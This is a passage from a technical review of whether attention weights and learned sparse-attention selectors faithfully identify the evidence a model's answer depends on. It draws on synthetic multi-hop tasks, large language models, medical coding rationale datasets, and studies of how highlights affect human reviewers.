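Individual selectors trained on attention scored from 0.36 to 0.98, while those trained on evidence sets scored from 0.99 to 1.00. For model A, the selector trained on attention always kept the first and last records and never kept the middle one. Keeping more blocks didn't fix this. When Allchin kept the most-attended blocks directly, without a trained selector, accuracy for the weakest model fell from 0.41 with three blocks to 0.26 with eight, because the additional blocks were distractors.

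The four models differ only in their random training seed, and their accuracy with the full context doesn't show which have misleading attention. A reviewer who had validated attention highlights on model B would have no warning that the highlights fail on model A.

Allchin's selectors pick one set of blocks for the entire pass, which is stricter than the sparse attention in use today. When he used attention to choose three blocks for each query in each layer, accuracy rose to between 0.94 and 1.00. The intermediate positions could then read the middle record. Attention is therefore a good guide to what each query should read, even in the models where it is a poor guide to what the answer depends on. Per-query selection can save computation while keeping accuracy high, but highlights based on it can miss evidence. A model can answer the question about Anna correctly while the selection at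 the answer position leaves out "Boris → Clara".

### Following attention back through the layers

The missing record is still present in the attention weights, at positions other than the last. Allchin recovered it by starting at the answer position with a strength of 1 and working back from the last layer to the first:

strength(*j*) ← max(strength(*j*), largest value of strength(*i*) × weight(*i*, *j*) over all positions *i*)

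If the answer position attends to the last record with a weight of 0.7, and the last record attends to the middle one with a weight of 0.6 in a lower layer, the middle record's strength is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Keeping the three strongest blocks gave 0.90 to 0.99 accuracy, and selectors trained on these blocks reached 0.98 to 0.99. Attention rollout, which adds up all the paths instead of keeping the strongest one, ranged from 0.24 to 0.99, because many weak paths together can outweigh the path that matters.

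Changing the task also helped. Allchin made a harder version in which the records were in random order and each context also held two chains leading to wrong answers. A model trained on this version has to attend to the whole chain, and a selector trained on its attention reached 0.97. That result comes from one model, because the other one he trained on the harder task failed to learn it. It suggests that how well attention records the evidence depends on what the training task forced the model to do. For a model trained on ordinary text, nobody knows in advance whether training forced it to attend to all the evidence.

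The selector from the harder task also worked on contexts with one more step than those it was trained on. It selected the right records almost every time, but the frozen model answered only 38 percent of these questions correctly, so a highlight can contain all the right evidence even when the answer is wrong.

### Obsolete records

When a key appears several times, attention instead includes too much. Allchin took the smallest set of blocks that covered 90 percent of the attention at the answer position. This set included at least one obsolete record on every example in all five models. It contained 13 to 15 of the 32 blocks, while the measured evidence set contained 1.4 to 1.6 on average.

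The 100 percent figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. With two obsolete records, as in training, a set of that size would include at least one about two thirds of the time if the blocks other than the current record were random. The three most-attended blocks are a better test, and they show that these models do attend to old values. They included an obsolete record in 70 to 99 percent of examples, depending on the model, while three random blocks would include one less than 20 percent of the time.

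Allchin's explanation is that attention fetches everything that matches the key, and later layers work out which value is current. If so, the old records are part of the computation, even though removing them doesn't change the answer. For a contract with an original deadline and an amended one, highlighting both could accurately show what the model read without telling the reviewer which date the answer depends on. Tracing attention back through the layers doesn't solve this, since the traced set kept an obsolete record in 91 to 100 percent of examples. Masking does distinguish the current record from obsolete ones, because the answer changes only when the current record is hidden.

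The extra records did not lower scores on the routing task. Both selectors scored 0.93, because three slots can hold old values as well as the current one.

When one record mattered and no other shared its key, the most-attended block was the right one in 99 percent of the cases the model solved. A reviewer could reasonably trust an attention highlight for a question like this, provided that something other than the highlight shows that only one record matters and that its key is unique.

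Allchin also compared the models with one another. On the single-record tasks, the 90 percent attention sets of two models overlapped by 0.38 to 0.46, where 1 means identical, while their measured evidence sets overlapped by 0.79 to 0.90. So the models solved the same problems using largely the same evidence, although their attention differed. But agreement alone doesn't show that the sets are accurate. When Allchin fixed the attention sets at three blocks, they overlapped by 0.76 but still contained obsolete records.

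### Where masking finds the wrong evidence

The multi-hop task also shows a weakness of sufficient sets. Allchin searched for a small set of blocks that preserved the answer, and in 86 to 100 percent of the solved examples the search returned only part of the chain. If the model is given only "Clara → 4821", it often answers 4821 because no other value is available. With the full context, hiding any one of the three records usually changed the answer, so the sufficient set doesn't show how the model got the answer from that context. The search for small evidence sets in intensive-care records, described above, doesn't guard against this kind of shortcut.

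To avoid this problem, Allchin's method for finding evidence without an answer key first hides each block in turn and keeps those whose removal clearly lowers the probability of the right answer, up to the budget. It looks for single blocks that are sufficient on their own only if it finds none in the first step, which handles repeated records. The selected blocks exactly matched the known evidence in 87 percent of examples.

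The method fails when a context contains two separate chains that lead to the same answer. Hiding any one record has little effect because the other chain is intact. The single blocks that preserve the answer are mostly shortcuts. The method found a complete chain in at most 7 percent of these examples, and ranking by attention did so in at most 27 percent. Real documents may well combine repetition and indirect reference, for example when two letters in a patient's file each refer to the same test result through a different report.

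A short highlight is also the wrong form of evidence for some questions. In the counting task, the model has to count the records in a given family. Even when Allchin kept every record in the family and hid the rest, the frozen models could not give the right number, though they had scored 87 to 93 percent with the full context. The answer seems to depend on the blocks that don't count toward the total as well as those that do.

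### Pretrained language models

Allchin repeated the tests on published models from the Qwen, Yi and Gemma families, with records written as sentences and some facts updated later in the text. Hiding the current record changed the answer in every case the models had answered correctly. On the same kind of question, Qwen2.5-3B answered 99 percent correctly, but in 58 percent of those correct cases it gave an obsolete record more attention than the current one. For Yi-1.5-9B, the figures were 100 and 72 percent.

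Part of this comes from the attention sink, the tendency of language models to put a lot of attention on the first few tokens whatever they contain. If an obsolete record comes first, it gets this attention. Without those cases, the rates fall to 48 percent for Qwen2.5-3B and 65 percent for Yi. The sink also explains most of the trouble with selectors trained on attention, which learned to keep the first record and so used up one of only two places.

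| Task for Qwen2.5-3B | Trained on attention | Trained on attention, first record excluded | Trained on evidence, first record excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated facts, 16 records | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Updated facts, 32 records | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| One matching record, 16 records | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| One matching record, 32 records | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

This correction eliminates the gap on updated facts. A gap remains when only one record matches, which is the case where attention did very well in the small models.

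Attention identified the evidence less well when a question required a chain of two records. Three of these models answered 81 to 95 percent of such questions correctly, but their attention, averaged or pooled over the heads, ranked both needed records in the top two in at most a tenth of the cases they solved. Tracing attention back through the layers did no better. Individual heads were more informative. When Allchin picked the best head on separate examples, its top two records were the right pair in 39 to 71 percent of solved cases. A reviewer could use such a head, but would first need a set of questions with known evidence to find it.

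Selectors trained on the known evidence did no better than random on this task. This may be because a selector can only find evidence that its inputs make visible, as Basu (2026) argues in *When Does Content-Based Routing Work?* He trained selectors to find one matching pair of tokens at least 200 positions from the question, and scored them against its known position. Selectors that compared tokens pair by pair, after a layer that gave each token some context, were right 98 to 99 percent of the time. Learned methods without that comparison were right 1 to 29 percent of the time. A selector on top of the frozen language model Pythia-1B reached 35 percent, and adding one attention layer raised this to 99.4 percent.

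Basu treats pairwise comparison as unavoidable, but a list of failed training runs can't support so strong a claim. His results do show again that finding evidence and using it are separate. Two of his systems selected the right position 99.5 percent of the time, but one answered 73 percent of the questions correctly and the other only 32 percent.

Allchin's largest tests, on models of up to 32 billion parameters, address a different problem, in which a system may have to discard most of a text to save memory before it knows the question. With 16,000 tokens and 10 percent of the blocks kept, Qwen2.5-32B still gave 98 percent of its correct answers when a selector trained on known evidence chose the blocks. This fell to 13 percent with a selector trained on attention, and to 7 percent when the system kept the blocks with the most accumulated attention. These figures measure whether a selector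 keeps what a future question might need, and provide little evidence about which text a model relied on for an answer it has already given.

Attention did much better when the question was available. On the same kind of retrieval task with a 7-billion-parameter model, ranking blocks by the attention they received from the question preserved 95 to 100 percent of the answers, compared with 78 percent for the selector trained on evidence. On research papers, KVzip, a published method that ranks stored tokens by the attention they get while the model repeats the text, preserved 86 percent of the answers with a quarter of the memory, compared with 51 percent for Allchin's selector. KVzip had an advantage because it could choose individual entries for each head instead of whole paragraphs, and it scored only 49 percent when restricted to paragraphs. So a poor result from one way of reading attention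 doesn't mean that attention in general works poorly.

### When the model adapts to its selector

To rule out co-adaptation, Allchin froze his models before training any selector. In *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (2026), Aquino-Michaels studied this effect in a 31-million-parameter language model. He added small gates that multiply each attention weight by a number between 0 and 1. In one condition, he trained the gates with the rest of the model for 50,000 steps. In the other, he left the gates at their random starting values and trained only the rest of the model.

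Aquino-Michaels compared the models by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better). The learned gates gave 48.73 and the random gates 49.83, while the same model with dense attention and no gates reached 37.32. Learning the gates therefore closed only 9 percent of the gap between random gates and dense attention. He calls this routing absorption. The rest of the model has about 80 times as many parameters as the gates, and it compensates for any mask so well that learning a better mask lowers perplexity only slightly.

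To test whether the gates had been too weak or had needed longer to train, he froze a dense model and trained only the gates. Perplexity fell from 46.86 to 37.33 within 500 steps.

This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because gates of this kind don't have to exclude any tokens, and if they all open, the model is dense again. Something close to this may have happened. Keeping only the 64 tokens with the highest attention, out of 512, gives a perplexity of 46.00, so gates that reach 37.33 must let through much more than those 64. A separate experiment provides better evidence that the gates can learn to rank tokens. Aquino-Michaels trained them for 1,000 steps to match the frozen model's attention, then kept only their top 64 tokens, and got 48.83, fairly close to 46.00. But these gates learned where attention goes, so they are subject to all the limits that Allchin found in attention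 as a target.

The frozen model had a perplexity of 46.86 with random gates it had not been trained with, while the model trained with random gates for 50,000 steps did worse, at 49.83. If training allows a model to compensate for its gates, the second model should have done better. The two setups may differ in some way that explains this, but the discrepancy makes the size of the effect hard to judge.

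Aquino-Michaels also replaced the soft gates of a jointly trained model with a hard choice of 64 tokens. Perplexity rose to 601.6, compared with 48.6 for a model trained without gates. He interprets this as a sign that the model had come to depend more on the form of its mask than on which tokens the mask favoured. When he instead trained a model with a new random mask at every pass, its perplexity was 78.19 even after he removed the masks, so random masking had damaged the model instead of making it robust.

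### Reading a jointly trained selector

If a random selector would have served almost as well, a learned selector's choice of a passage is weak evidence that the passage was relevant. Under absorption, most of the training reward for finding the right text disappears because the rest of the model learns to cope with bad choices, as it did in Arthanari and colleagues' control with random selection.

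But absorption doesn't make the selection an inaccurate record of what the model read. If a hard mask keeps 64 tokens, the attention layer reads those 64, even if a model trained differently could have done as well with another set. Two models trained with different selectors can perform equally well while each depends heavily on its own selector. To test whether a particular model depends on its selection, a tester has to change which tokens are selected in that model without changing its weights.

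So a jointly trained selector may still help show whether the model read a passage, within the limits that copying between layers imposes. It is much less useful for showing whether that passage is the one that supports the answer, which is what readers usually take a highlight to mean.

### From 31 million parameters to large systems

Aquino-Michaels expects absorption to get worse with scale, since larger models have more parameters to compensate with. He tested this on Qwen3-1.7B by adding gates to every layer and letting the attention weights of some layers adapt.

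| Layers free to adapt, out of 28 | Perplexity, learned gates | Perplexity, random gates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.71 | 42.26 |
| 2 | 10.13 | 23.07 |
| 4 | 10.03 | 21.04 |
| 8 | 10.48 | 17.40 |

As he predicted, the gap shrinks as more layers adapt, because the model performs better with random gates. The learned gates stay near 10 throughout and still have a clear advantage at the end. This supports co-adaptation at 1.7 billion parameters, but it doesn't show that learned gates become as uninformative as random ones. In a second test, with gates on only one layer, learned and random gates both gave 8.80. This is weaker evidence because the other 27 layers could still function normally.

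Large systems also train their selectors differently. In Aquino-Michaels's main experiment, the gates learned from errors in predicting the next token, the signal that the rest of the model can absorb. The indexer in *DeepSeek-V3.2* instead learns from attention, and *IndexCache* (2026) notes that this training signal is cut off from the rest of the model. *LatentIndex* (2026) trains its indexers in the same two stages on the smaller DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

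This procedure removes the main reason the gates failed to learn, but co-adaptation can return in the second stage, when the model trains on the tokens that the indexer selects. If the indexer and the model's attention agree closely at the end, the indexer may have learned which tokens the model needs, or the model may have adapted to the tokens it was given.

One result from a large system suggests that the choice of tokens still matters. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) compares training with and without an initial period of full attention. Without it, poor early selections made the model attend to uninformative tokens, which weakened both the model and its indexer. The version with the initial period did better on short texts and on retrieval from long ones. If the rest of the model could compensate for any selection, the poor early selections should have mattered less. But neither version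 used random selection throughout, so the comparison doesn't measure how much learned selection helps.

Absorption also has limits. Aquino-Michaels measured next-token prediction on passages of 512 tokens, where much of the useful context is nearby and soft gates block nothing completely. In a contract of 128,000 tokens, however, a random route may leave a needed clause off every path to the answer, and then no change to the weights can bring it back. Allchin's frozen models answered only 4 percent of multi-hop questions correctly with three random blocks. Absorption is therefore likely to be weakest when a model must retrieve a specific fact from a long text, which is also where reviewers most want a highlight.

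Information can also reach the answer without being selected by the indexer. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Flash as having 41 layers with access to the whole context. In 21 of them an indexer selects 512 entries, and the other 20 read a version of the text compressed by a factor of 128. Some information about an unselected clause can reach the answer through the compressed version, so the model could learn to tolerate a poor indexer after all. Similarly, Aquino-Michaels expects the compressed text and the window of recent tokens to contribute more than the learned selection in the earlier Native Sparse Attention. He proposes to test this by replacing the learned selection with a random one and keeping the rest of the design. The experiment would be most informative for a reviewer if it were done both by retraining the model with random selection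 and by replacing the selection in the finished model.

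## Agreement between selected text and evidence marked by experts

Because real documents lack an answer key like the one in Allchin's records, researchers ask experts to mark the text that supports each answer, then compare the marks with the text the model selected. Agreement measures the selection's plausibility, and reviewers can use disagreements to decide where to test what the model relied on.

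### Scoring the overlap

Suppose a discharge summary has 1,000 tokens and an expert marks 10 of them as evidence for the aneurysm code. A model highlights 20 tokens, including 6 of the expert's 10. Three numbers describe the overlap:

precision = 6 / 20 = 30 percent

recall = 6 / 10 = 60 percent

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 40 percent

Researchers also score whole passages, or spans. Under exact span matching, a highlight counts only if it starts and ends where the expert's mark does, so "ruptured aneurysm" doesn't match "aneurysm". Position-independent matching accepts the same words elsewhere in the note, which is fairer when a note repeats a diagnosis.

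If a model gives every token a weight, researchers can score the weights without choosing a cut-off. AUC is the chance that a random marked token has a higher weight than a random unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Attention mass is the total weight on the marked tokens. The two measures can differ sharply. For example, if each of the 10 marked tokens has a weight of 0.002 and each of the other 990 has about 0.001, AUC is a perfect 1 but the mass is only 2 percent.

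AUC also makes short highlights look more accurate than they are. The 20-token highlight above would score about 0.79, counting ties as half, although it misses four of the marked tokens and most of its own tokens are unmarked.

### A physician's rating of CAML

Mullenbach and colleagues asked a clinician to rate CAML's highlights. According to Wood-Doughty and colleagues, the clinician read four 14-token snippets for each of 100 discharge summaries, each snippet chosen by a different method, and judged whether they were informative about the code. CAML's snippets scored 46, those of a logistic regression 41, and those of a convolutional network without CAML's attention 36.

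The method that scored highest, at 48, looked for the four-word phrase most similar to the code's official description. This method makes no prediction, so its snippets can't show what any model relied on. A snippet that repeats the name of the diagnosis looks like good evidence regardless of how it was found.

The rating is also hard to reproduce. Wood-Doughty and colleagues tried, but the surviving records didn't show which method had produced which snippet. They retrained or rebuilt the methods and matched them to the snippets as well as they could, which gave CAML 54 instead of 46 and the convolutional network 46 instead of 36. They then trained a classifier to predict the clinician's labels, but it matched only 67 percent of them.

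### MDACE

Marked passages are easier to reuse than ratings, because anyone can check a new model's selections against them. In 2023, Hua Cheng, Rana Jafari and colleagues published MDACE, a dataset in which professional medical coders marked the text that supported each code. Its records come from MIMIC-III, the public collection of hospital records also used to train CAML.

Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* that the marks in MDACE are sparse. An average document has 14 marked passages for about 12 codes, so most codes have only one. In one note, the only mark for long-term use of antiplatelet drugs is "plavix 75mg". The note later lists the same drug under its generic name, clopidogrel, but a model that highlighted this entry would score zero even under position-independent matching.

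MDACE's codes also often differ from the original ones in MIMIC-III. Its coders coded each record from scratch in ICD-10, and the developers then converted the results to the older ICD-9 codes that MIMIC-III uses. On average, only 37 percent of a document's codes overlap with the original ones. For the same hospital stays, 78 percent of the eight highest-ranked codes from PLM-ICD, a coding model built on a medical language model, were correct by the original labels, and 55 percent were correct by MDACE's. So a model can do badly on MDACE because it learned different coding decisions, regardless of the evidence it used.

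Li and colleagues therefore made their own dataset from 150 discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV, a newer collection from the same hospital. The annotators, who had medical degrees, received the original codes and marked everything that supported them, including medications and indirect evidence. They marked about 36 passages per summary for 15 codes.

### Attention and language models as sources of evidence

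Li and colleagues used this dataset to compare three coding models that compute separate attention weights for each code. CAML encodes the text with a convolutional network, LAAT with a BiLSTM, and PLM-ICD with a transformer.

Li and colleagues also tested faithfulness by masking tokens, but they measured the change in how many top-ranked codes were correct rather than in confidence. PLM-ICD did best when it could read only its 200 most-attended tokens, about 11 to 16 percent of the text. Its precision fell by 10 percent when it had 50 codes to choose from and by 25 percent with the full list. Removing the most-attended tokens hurt LAAT most on three of the four datasets, while PLM-ICD lost less. Li and colleagues suggest that PLM-ICD's pretraining helps it find relevant information in the remaining text. If so, its most-attended tokens are close to sufficient for its predictions but often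 not necessary.

Correctness is an indirect measure of faithfulness. If masking text changes one wrong code to another, the score stays the same even though the text affected the output.

To assess plausibility, Li and colleagues also asked language models to copy out the text that supports each code. As a simple baseline, they used an existing dataset that links medical terms in the notes to standard concepts. The table covers 64 summaries, in which the annotators marked 11,000 to 13,000 tokens, depending on how the model splits words.

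| Source of the highlights | Tokens highlighted | Marked tokens found (recall, %) | Token F1 (%) | Span F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAML, top 200 tokens | 150,968 | 21.8 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| LAAT, top 200 tokens | 160,732 | 37.3 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| PLM-ICD, top 200 tokens | 173,633 | 31.8 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Linked medical terms | 5,629 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 28,800 | 48.9 | 27.8 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 27,639 | 51.5 | 30.1 | 21.6 |

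*Exact matches, counted separately for each code.*

Li and colleagues conclude that attention does not align with human explanations. The F1 scores exaggerate the mismatch, because the highlights contained 200 tokens per code, far more than the annotators marked. LAAT's token F1 could not have exceeded about 13 percent even if its highlights had contained every marked token. Recall is more informative. A random highlight of 200 tokens would contain roughly 11 to 16 percent of the marks, so LAAT and PLM-ICD did clearly better than chance and CAML slightly better. The linked terms covered far fewer of the marks than any of the three, but had a higher F1 because they contained so few tokens.

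Language models still agree much better with the annotators, finding half of the marked tokens while selecting a sixth as much text. But Li and colleagues gave them the code and asked for supporting text, so these models acted as additional readers of the note. Gemini's passages could seem a persuasive explanation for a code CAML assigned, even though Gemini has no information about how CAML assigned it.

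Agreement also depends on whether the model has learned the annotators' habits. For the hypertension code, Gemini's token F1 doubled from 27 to 54 percent when the prompt included examples of human marks. Most of the gain came from highlighting less text, 182 tokens instead of 526. Gemini found about the same share of the human-marked tokens with the examples (88 of 145) as without them (92 of 155).

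### Removing the text that attention selects

A reviewer can test reliance in medical coding without evidence marked by experts. *CoLa-ICD* (Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman, 2026) did this for a model that adds synonyms and other medical terms to each code's description and uses them to search the note. For each code, removing the five consecutive tokens with the most attention lowered the code's predicted probability by 9.7 percentage points on average, compared with 2.3 points for five consecutive tokens chosen at random.

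This is direct evidence that the model used the attended text, but the control is weak. In a note of 1,500 to 2,000 words, five random tokens will usually be unrelated to the code. Removing a little-attended phrase about the same illness would be a stricter test. The average drop was also modest, so the model may also have relied on repeated mentions or other evidence outside the highlighted text.

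Cheng and colleagues report a stronger effect for rare codes, where removing the attended text caused a drop of 11.3 points. But removing random text also caused a larger drop for rare codes than for all codes, at 3.7 points. The difference between the two drops was therefore 7.6 points for rare codes, practically the same as the 7.4 points for all codes.

They also found smaller differences after removing parts of the model, such as the added medical terms, and inferred that these parts help attention select useful evidence. The full model may also have assigned higher probabilities to begin with, which could then drop by more.

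### Attention conditioned on a clinical question

In medical coding, the condition comes from a fixed list of codes. *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues, 2019) instead used questions that each named a treatment, a comparator such as a placebo, and an outcome. Given the full report of a trial, the model had to predict whether the treatment significantly increased the outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference.

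Doctors wrote more than 10,000 such questions about 2,419 reports and marked the supporting text. The right passage often depends on which outcome the question is about. For example, one report found that the drug infliximab did not differ from placebo in its effect on menstrual pain, but that patients who took it used more painkillers.

The researchers compared attention computed from both the report and the three parts of the question with attention computed from the report alone. Before training some versions to answer, they also pretrained them to attend to the text the doctors had marked.

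| Attention | F1 on answers | AUC for marked tokens | Attention mass on marked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | 0.508 | 0.759 | 4.7% |
| Report only, pretrained on marks | 0.505 | 0.880 | 12.9% |
| Conditioned on the question | 0.505 | 0.706 | 5.9% |
| Conditioned, pretrained on marks | 0.520 | 0.836 | 12.5% |

Even the pretrained models put less than 14 percent of their attention on the marked evidence, partly because softmax gives some weight to all of the roughly 4,200 tokens in a report. If 40 tokens are marked, each would need more than 900 times the weight of an unmarked token for the marked tokens to receive 90 percent of the attention. Sparse attention would raise the marked tokens' share by setting small weights to zero, even if it ranked the tokens no better. This share is therefore a poor way to compare dense and sparse models.

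The AUC figures make the agreement look better than it is. At an AUC of 0.88, a marked token ranks, on average, below 12 percent of the unmarked ones, or about 500 tokens in a typical report, so a highlight of the top 30 tokens could miss the evidence entirely.

Attention that ignored the question also had the higher AUC, with or without pretraining. Its weights for a given report are the same for every question, so it can't have picked out the evidence for a particular outcome. It probably scored well because sentences that report results resemble one another in containing comparisons and p-values.

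Low attention to the evidence may also be an accurate sign that the model barely used it. A model given only the question, without the report, reached an F1 of 0.472, not far below the best model's 0.520. A model given only the marked passages reached 0.739. The evidence was therefore very helpful, but most models made little use of it. Lehman and colleagues conclude that their models were "not learning to attend well".

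### Training attention to match the marks

Pretraining on the doctors' marks nearly tripled the attention mass of the report-only model, but its answers did not improve. For conditioned attention, F1 rose slightly, from 0.505 to 0.520. When the researchers then trained the models to answer questions, AUC fell steeply from its peak. They describe this as a kind of forgetting caused by the change of objective. The fall would also be expected if a model could answer nearly as well from the question alone, because training on answers would then do little to keep its attention on the evidence.

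Later studies have continued to train models on evidence and their main task together. Li and colleagues trained PLM-ICD to assign codes while matching its attention to passages chosen by Gemini. For its top 50 tokens, token F1 against the human marks rose from 9.5 to 10.6 percent, and coding accuracy hardly changed. They also trained a model to label evidence passages directly. Its passages agreed much better with the human marks, with a span F1 of 26.5 percent, but it was less accurate at coding.

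*From Documents to Spans* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to write out each piece of evidence before its code, instead of using attention highlights. On MDACE, the model's evidence had a hit rate of 74.5 percent when any overlap with an expert's mark counted, and 54.2 percent when the shared tokens had to make up more than half of the combined text. Coders can check the evidence easily because 98.9 percent of it appeared word for word in the notes. But the model still has access to the rest of the note while it writes the code, so the quoted passage may not have determined which code it wrote.

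EASE, a method for models that answer questions about images, comes closest to supervising attention on the evidence itself. In *Attend to Evidence*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a reinforcement learning reward for correct answers can't distinguish an answer based on the image from a lucky guess or one based on what is usually true. EASE adds a penalty to this reward when attention falls outside the part of the image that supports the answer.

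The evidence regions are boxes around parts of the image. Some come from existing datasets. For the rest, an automated pipeline extracts phrases that describe the evidence, other models find the matching parts of the image, and further checks filter the results. EASE turns each box into a smooth target that is highest at the centre, with a little weight everywhere else. The penalty compares this target with the model's attention, averaged over the heads, in one layer two thirds of the way up. It applies only when the answer is correct. Users don't need to supply boxes after training.

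All three models tested scored an average of 2.5 to 3.1 points higher across 11 benchmarks when trained with EASE than with the same training without it. The gains suggest that the extra training taught the models something useful about where to look, but they don't show that a particular answer depended on the region with the most attention.

One reason is that Hu and colleagues rescale attention to sum to one over the image alone, which leaves out how much attention the model gives to the image compared with the text. Suppose a user asks a model for the colour of a banana in an image. The model could give 1 percent of its attention to the image, all of it on the banana, and answer "yellow" from general knowledge. Its rescaled attention would match the evidence perfectly, even though it would give the same answer if the banana were green.

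Training on the experts' marks also makes attention less useful as independent evidence of what a model relied on. Pruthi and colleagues trained attention away from words that their models still used. Training can also move attention toward words that a model doesn't need, so the highlighted text can match the marks even if the model didn't rely on it.

Masking tests reliance more directly. Hu and colleagues compare the effect of hiding the marked evidence with the effect of hiding a matched region of the image. If hiding the evidence worsens the answers more, the answers depend on that region. But they could depend on it even if the model's attention were entirely elsewhere, so this comparison doesn't test whether the highlight is accurate. To show that EASE increased reliance, one would have to compare the drop in performance from masking the evidence before and after the extra training.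 To show that the highlight is accurate, one would also have to mask regions that the model attends to but nobody marked.

### Limits of the human standard

Experts often disagree about what counts as evidence. In Li and colleagues' dataset, one annotator marked all 150 summaries and another checked some of the codes in 13 of them. They agreed more about which words mattered (token F1 of 53 percent) than about where a passage should begin and end (span F1 of 32 percent). A near-zero span score for attention is therefore partly due to the difficulty of matching passage boundaries, which people also find hard.

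The checker marked about 80 percent of the tokens that the main annotator had marked, but the main annotator had marked only 44 percent of the tokens the checker marked. Models are scored against the main annotator's marks, so if the sample is typical, a model would lose points for highlighting many words that another medically trained reader accepts as evidence.

Some of the experts' marks are doubtful. The dataset marks "aspirin" and "Plavix" as evidence for long-term use of anticoagulants, but both are antiplatelet drugs, and long-term use of those has its own code. A model that correctly ignored these words when assigning the anticoagulant code would look less plausible.

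In a pilot, Lehman and colleagues gave their doctors individual comments and had them reconsider the same questions. Agreement on the answers rose from 0.58 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect, and stayed high, at 0.75, on a further set of questions. This feedback made the labels more consistent, but it also means they partly follow rules the doctors learned for the task.

Sometimes the text contains no evidence to mark. Zhang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 to search for supporting passages in MIMIC-IV and found none for 20.6 percent of about 1.8 million code assignments. They explain that hospital coders worked from the patient's full chart, while the public release contains only the discharge summaries. A code can therefore be correct even when its evidence is in a document the model never receives.

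The true share of unsupported codes may be lower. In a much smaller sample, Li and colleagues' annotators found no support for about 7 percent of codes. These annotators could mark indirect evidence, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked Llama for passages that directly support the code. Llama may also have missed some of those passages. Li and colleagues attribute the unsupported codes in their sample mainly to mistakes by the original coders rather than to missing documents.

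Under either explanation, the model gets credit in training for predicting the code whether or not the text supports it, so it learns to use whatever tends to accompany the code. A history of nicotine dependence was among the codes that most often lacked support. If the summary doesn't mention smoking, a model might infer the code from a lung disease. The answer would count as correct, but no coder would accept the highlighted text as evidence of smoking.

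### Telling a shortcut from a missing mark

When a model highlights text that the expert didn't mark, the model may have taken a shortcut or the expert may have missed something. Cheng and colleagues give an example from GKI-ICD, a model they compare with their own. For an endoscopy of the small intestine, it highlighted the word "antrum", which refers to part of the stomach. They consider the word barely relevant and think the model highlighted it because certain words and codes tend to occur together. An endoscope passes through the stomach to reach the small intestine, so their explanation is plausible, but the highlight alone doesn't show that the model relied on the word.

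A reviewer should first remove every occurrence of "antrum" and rerun the model. If the probability of the code stays the same, there is no sign that the prediction depended on the word, and the mismatch is better evidence about attention than about the prediction. The reviewer should still check whether the model could have used related words, such as "stomach", instead.

If the probability falls, the model relied on the word. To check whether it should have, an expert who hasn't seen the model's output can read the passage and judge whether it supports the code. "Clopidogrel" in the MDACE note would pass this check, so the annotation is at fault in that case. "Antrum" would probably fail, because the word can appear in a note about stomach surgery when no endoscopy was done.

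Expert approval doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a model can rely too heavily on relevant text. Insulin on a medication list is reasonable evidence of diabetes, but hospitals also give it to patients whose blood sugar is high for other reasons. A reviewer can edit the note so that it gives another reason for the insulin and rules out diabetes. If the model still assigns the diabetes code, it is using the drug as a shortcut. Testing several notes is better than testing one, since a single edit may change the output for unrelated reasons.

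When the expert marks a passage that the model doesn't highlight, the reviewer should run a similar test by removing the passage. If the model then no longer assigns the code, it relied on the passage and the highlight is incomplete. If the model still assigns the code, the reviewer should also remove any repetitions of the passage before concluding that the model ignored the evidence.

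## Whether reviewers judge models better when shown the selection

Removing a passage and rerunning the model takes time, access to the model and some technical skill. Many reviewers will have only the document, the model's output and a highlight. Researchers have studied whether highlights help such people, but they define help differently. Some ask whether people like the explanation, some whether people can predict the model's output from it, and some whether people catch more of the model's errors with it.

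For an audit, the selection needs to help reviewers find the model's mistakes. Reviewers already have the output, so they don't need to predict it, and a highlight can be pleasant to read without exposing any mistakes. The clinician's ratings of CAML's snippets, for example, don't show whether the snippets would have helped anyone find a wrong code. Mistakes here also include correct answers reached on the wrong grounds, such as a correct code that the model based on the patient's insurance status.

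### Liking an explanation and catching errors

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) measured both liking and reliance. In the study, 208 crowdworkers each judged eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Everyone saw a language model's verdict, how certain the model was, and two documents they could open. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a control group got neither. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

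Participants who got either kind of explanation gave higher helpfulness ratings (3.9 and 3.8 out of 5) than the control group did (3.3). But they used wrong verdicts about as often with explanations (39 and 32 percent of the time) as without them (36 percent), and the differences were not significant. Participants who got explanations were also less likely to open all the evidence documents: 55 to 57 percent did, compared with 83 percent of the control group.

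Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence let participants evaluate the model successfully. Their experiment can't show this, because every group had access to the documents. Sun warns that explanations built on evidence could be highly persuasive if they cherry-pick it or use it out of context.

### Recovering a model's decision from a few words

*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) tested how well a reader can predict a classifier's label for a text from a selection of its words. An explainer picks the words, and the reader, either a person or a simple model that counts words, sees only those words in shuffled order and guesses the label. The success rate is the share of texts for which the guess matches the classifier's label, even if that label is wrong.

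In one task, the classifier decided whether film reviews were positive or negative. In the other, it decided whether one sentence implied or contradicted another. For that task, readers saw the second sentence in full but only selected words from the first. Two people per task read the selections from 200 texts.

| How the explainer picked words | Film reviews: people | Film reviews: model | Sentence pairs: people | Sentence pairs: model |
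|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradients | 73.5 | 84.5 | 65.8 | 72.5 |
| Repeated erasure | 89.3 | 94.0 | 72.5 | 73.5 |
| Most softmax attention | 89.3 | 93.0 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| Most sparsemax attention | 89.0 | 89.5 | 68.3 | 88.0 |
| All words with sparsemax attention above zero | 87.8 | 92.5 | 72.3 | 82.0 |
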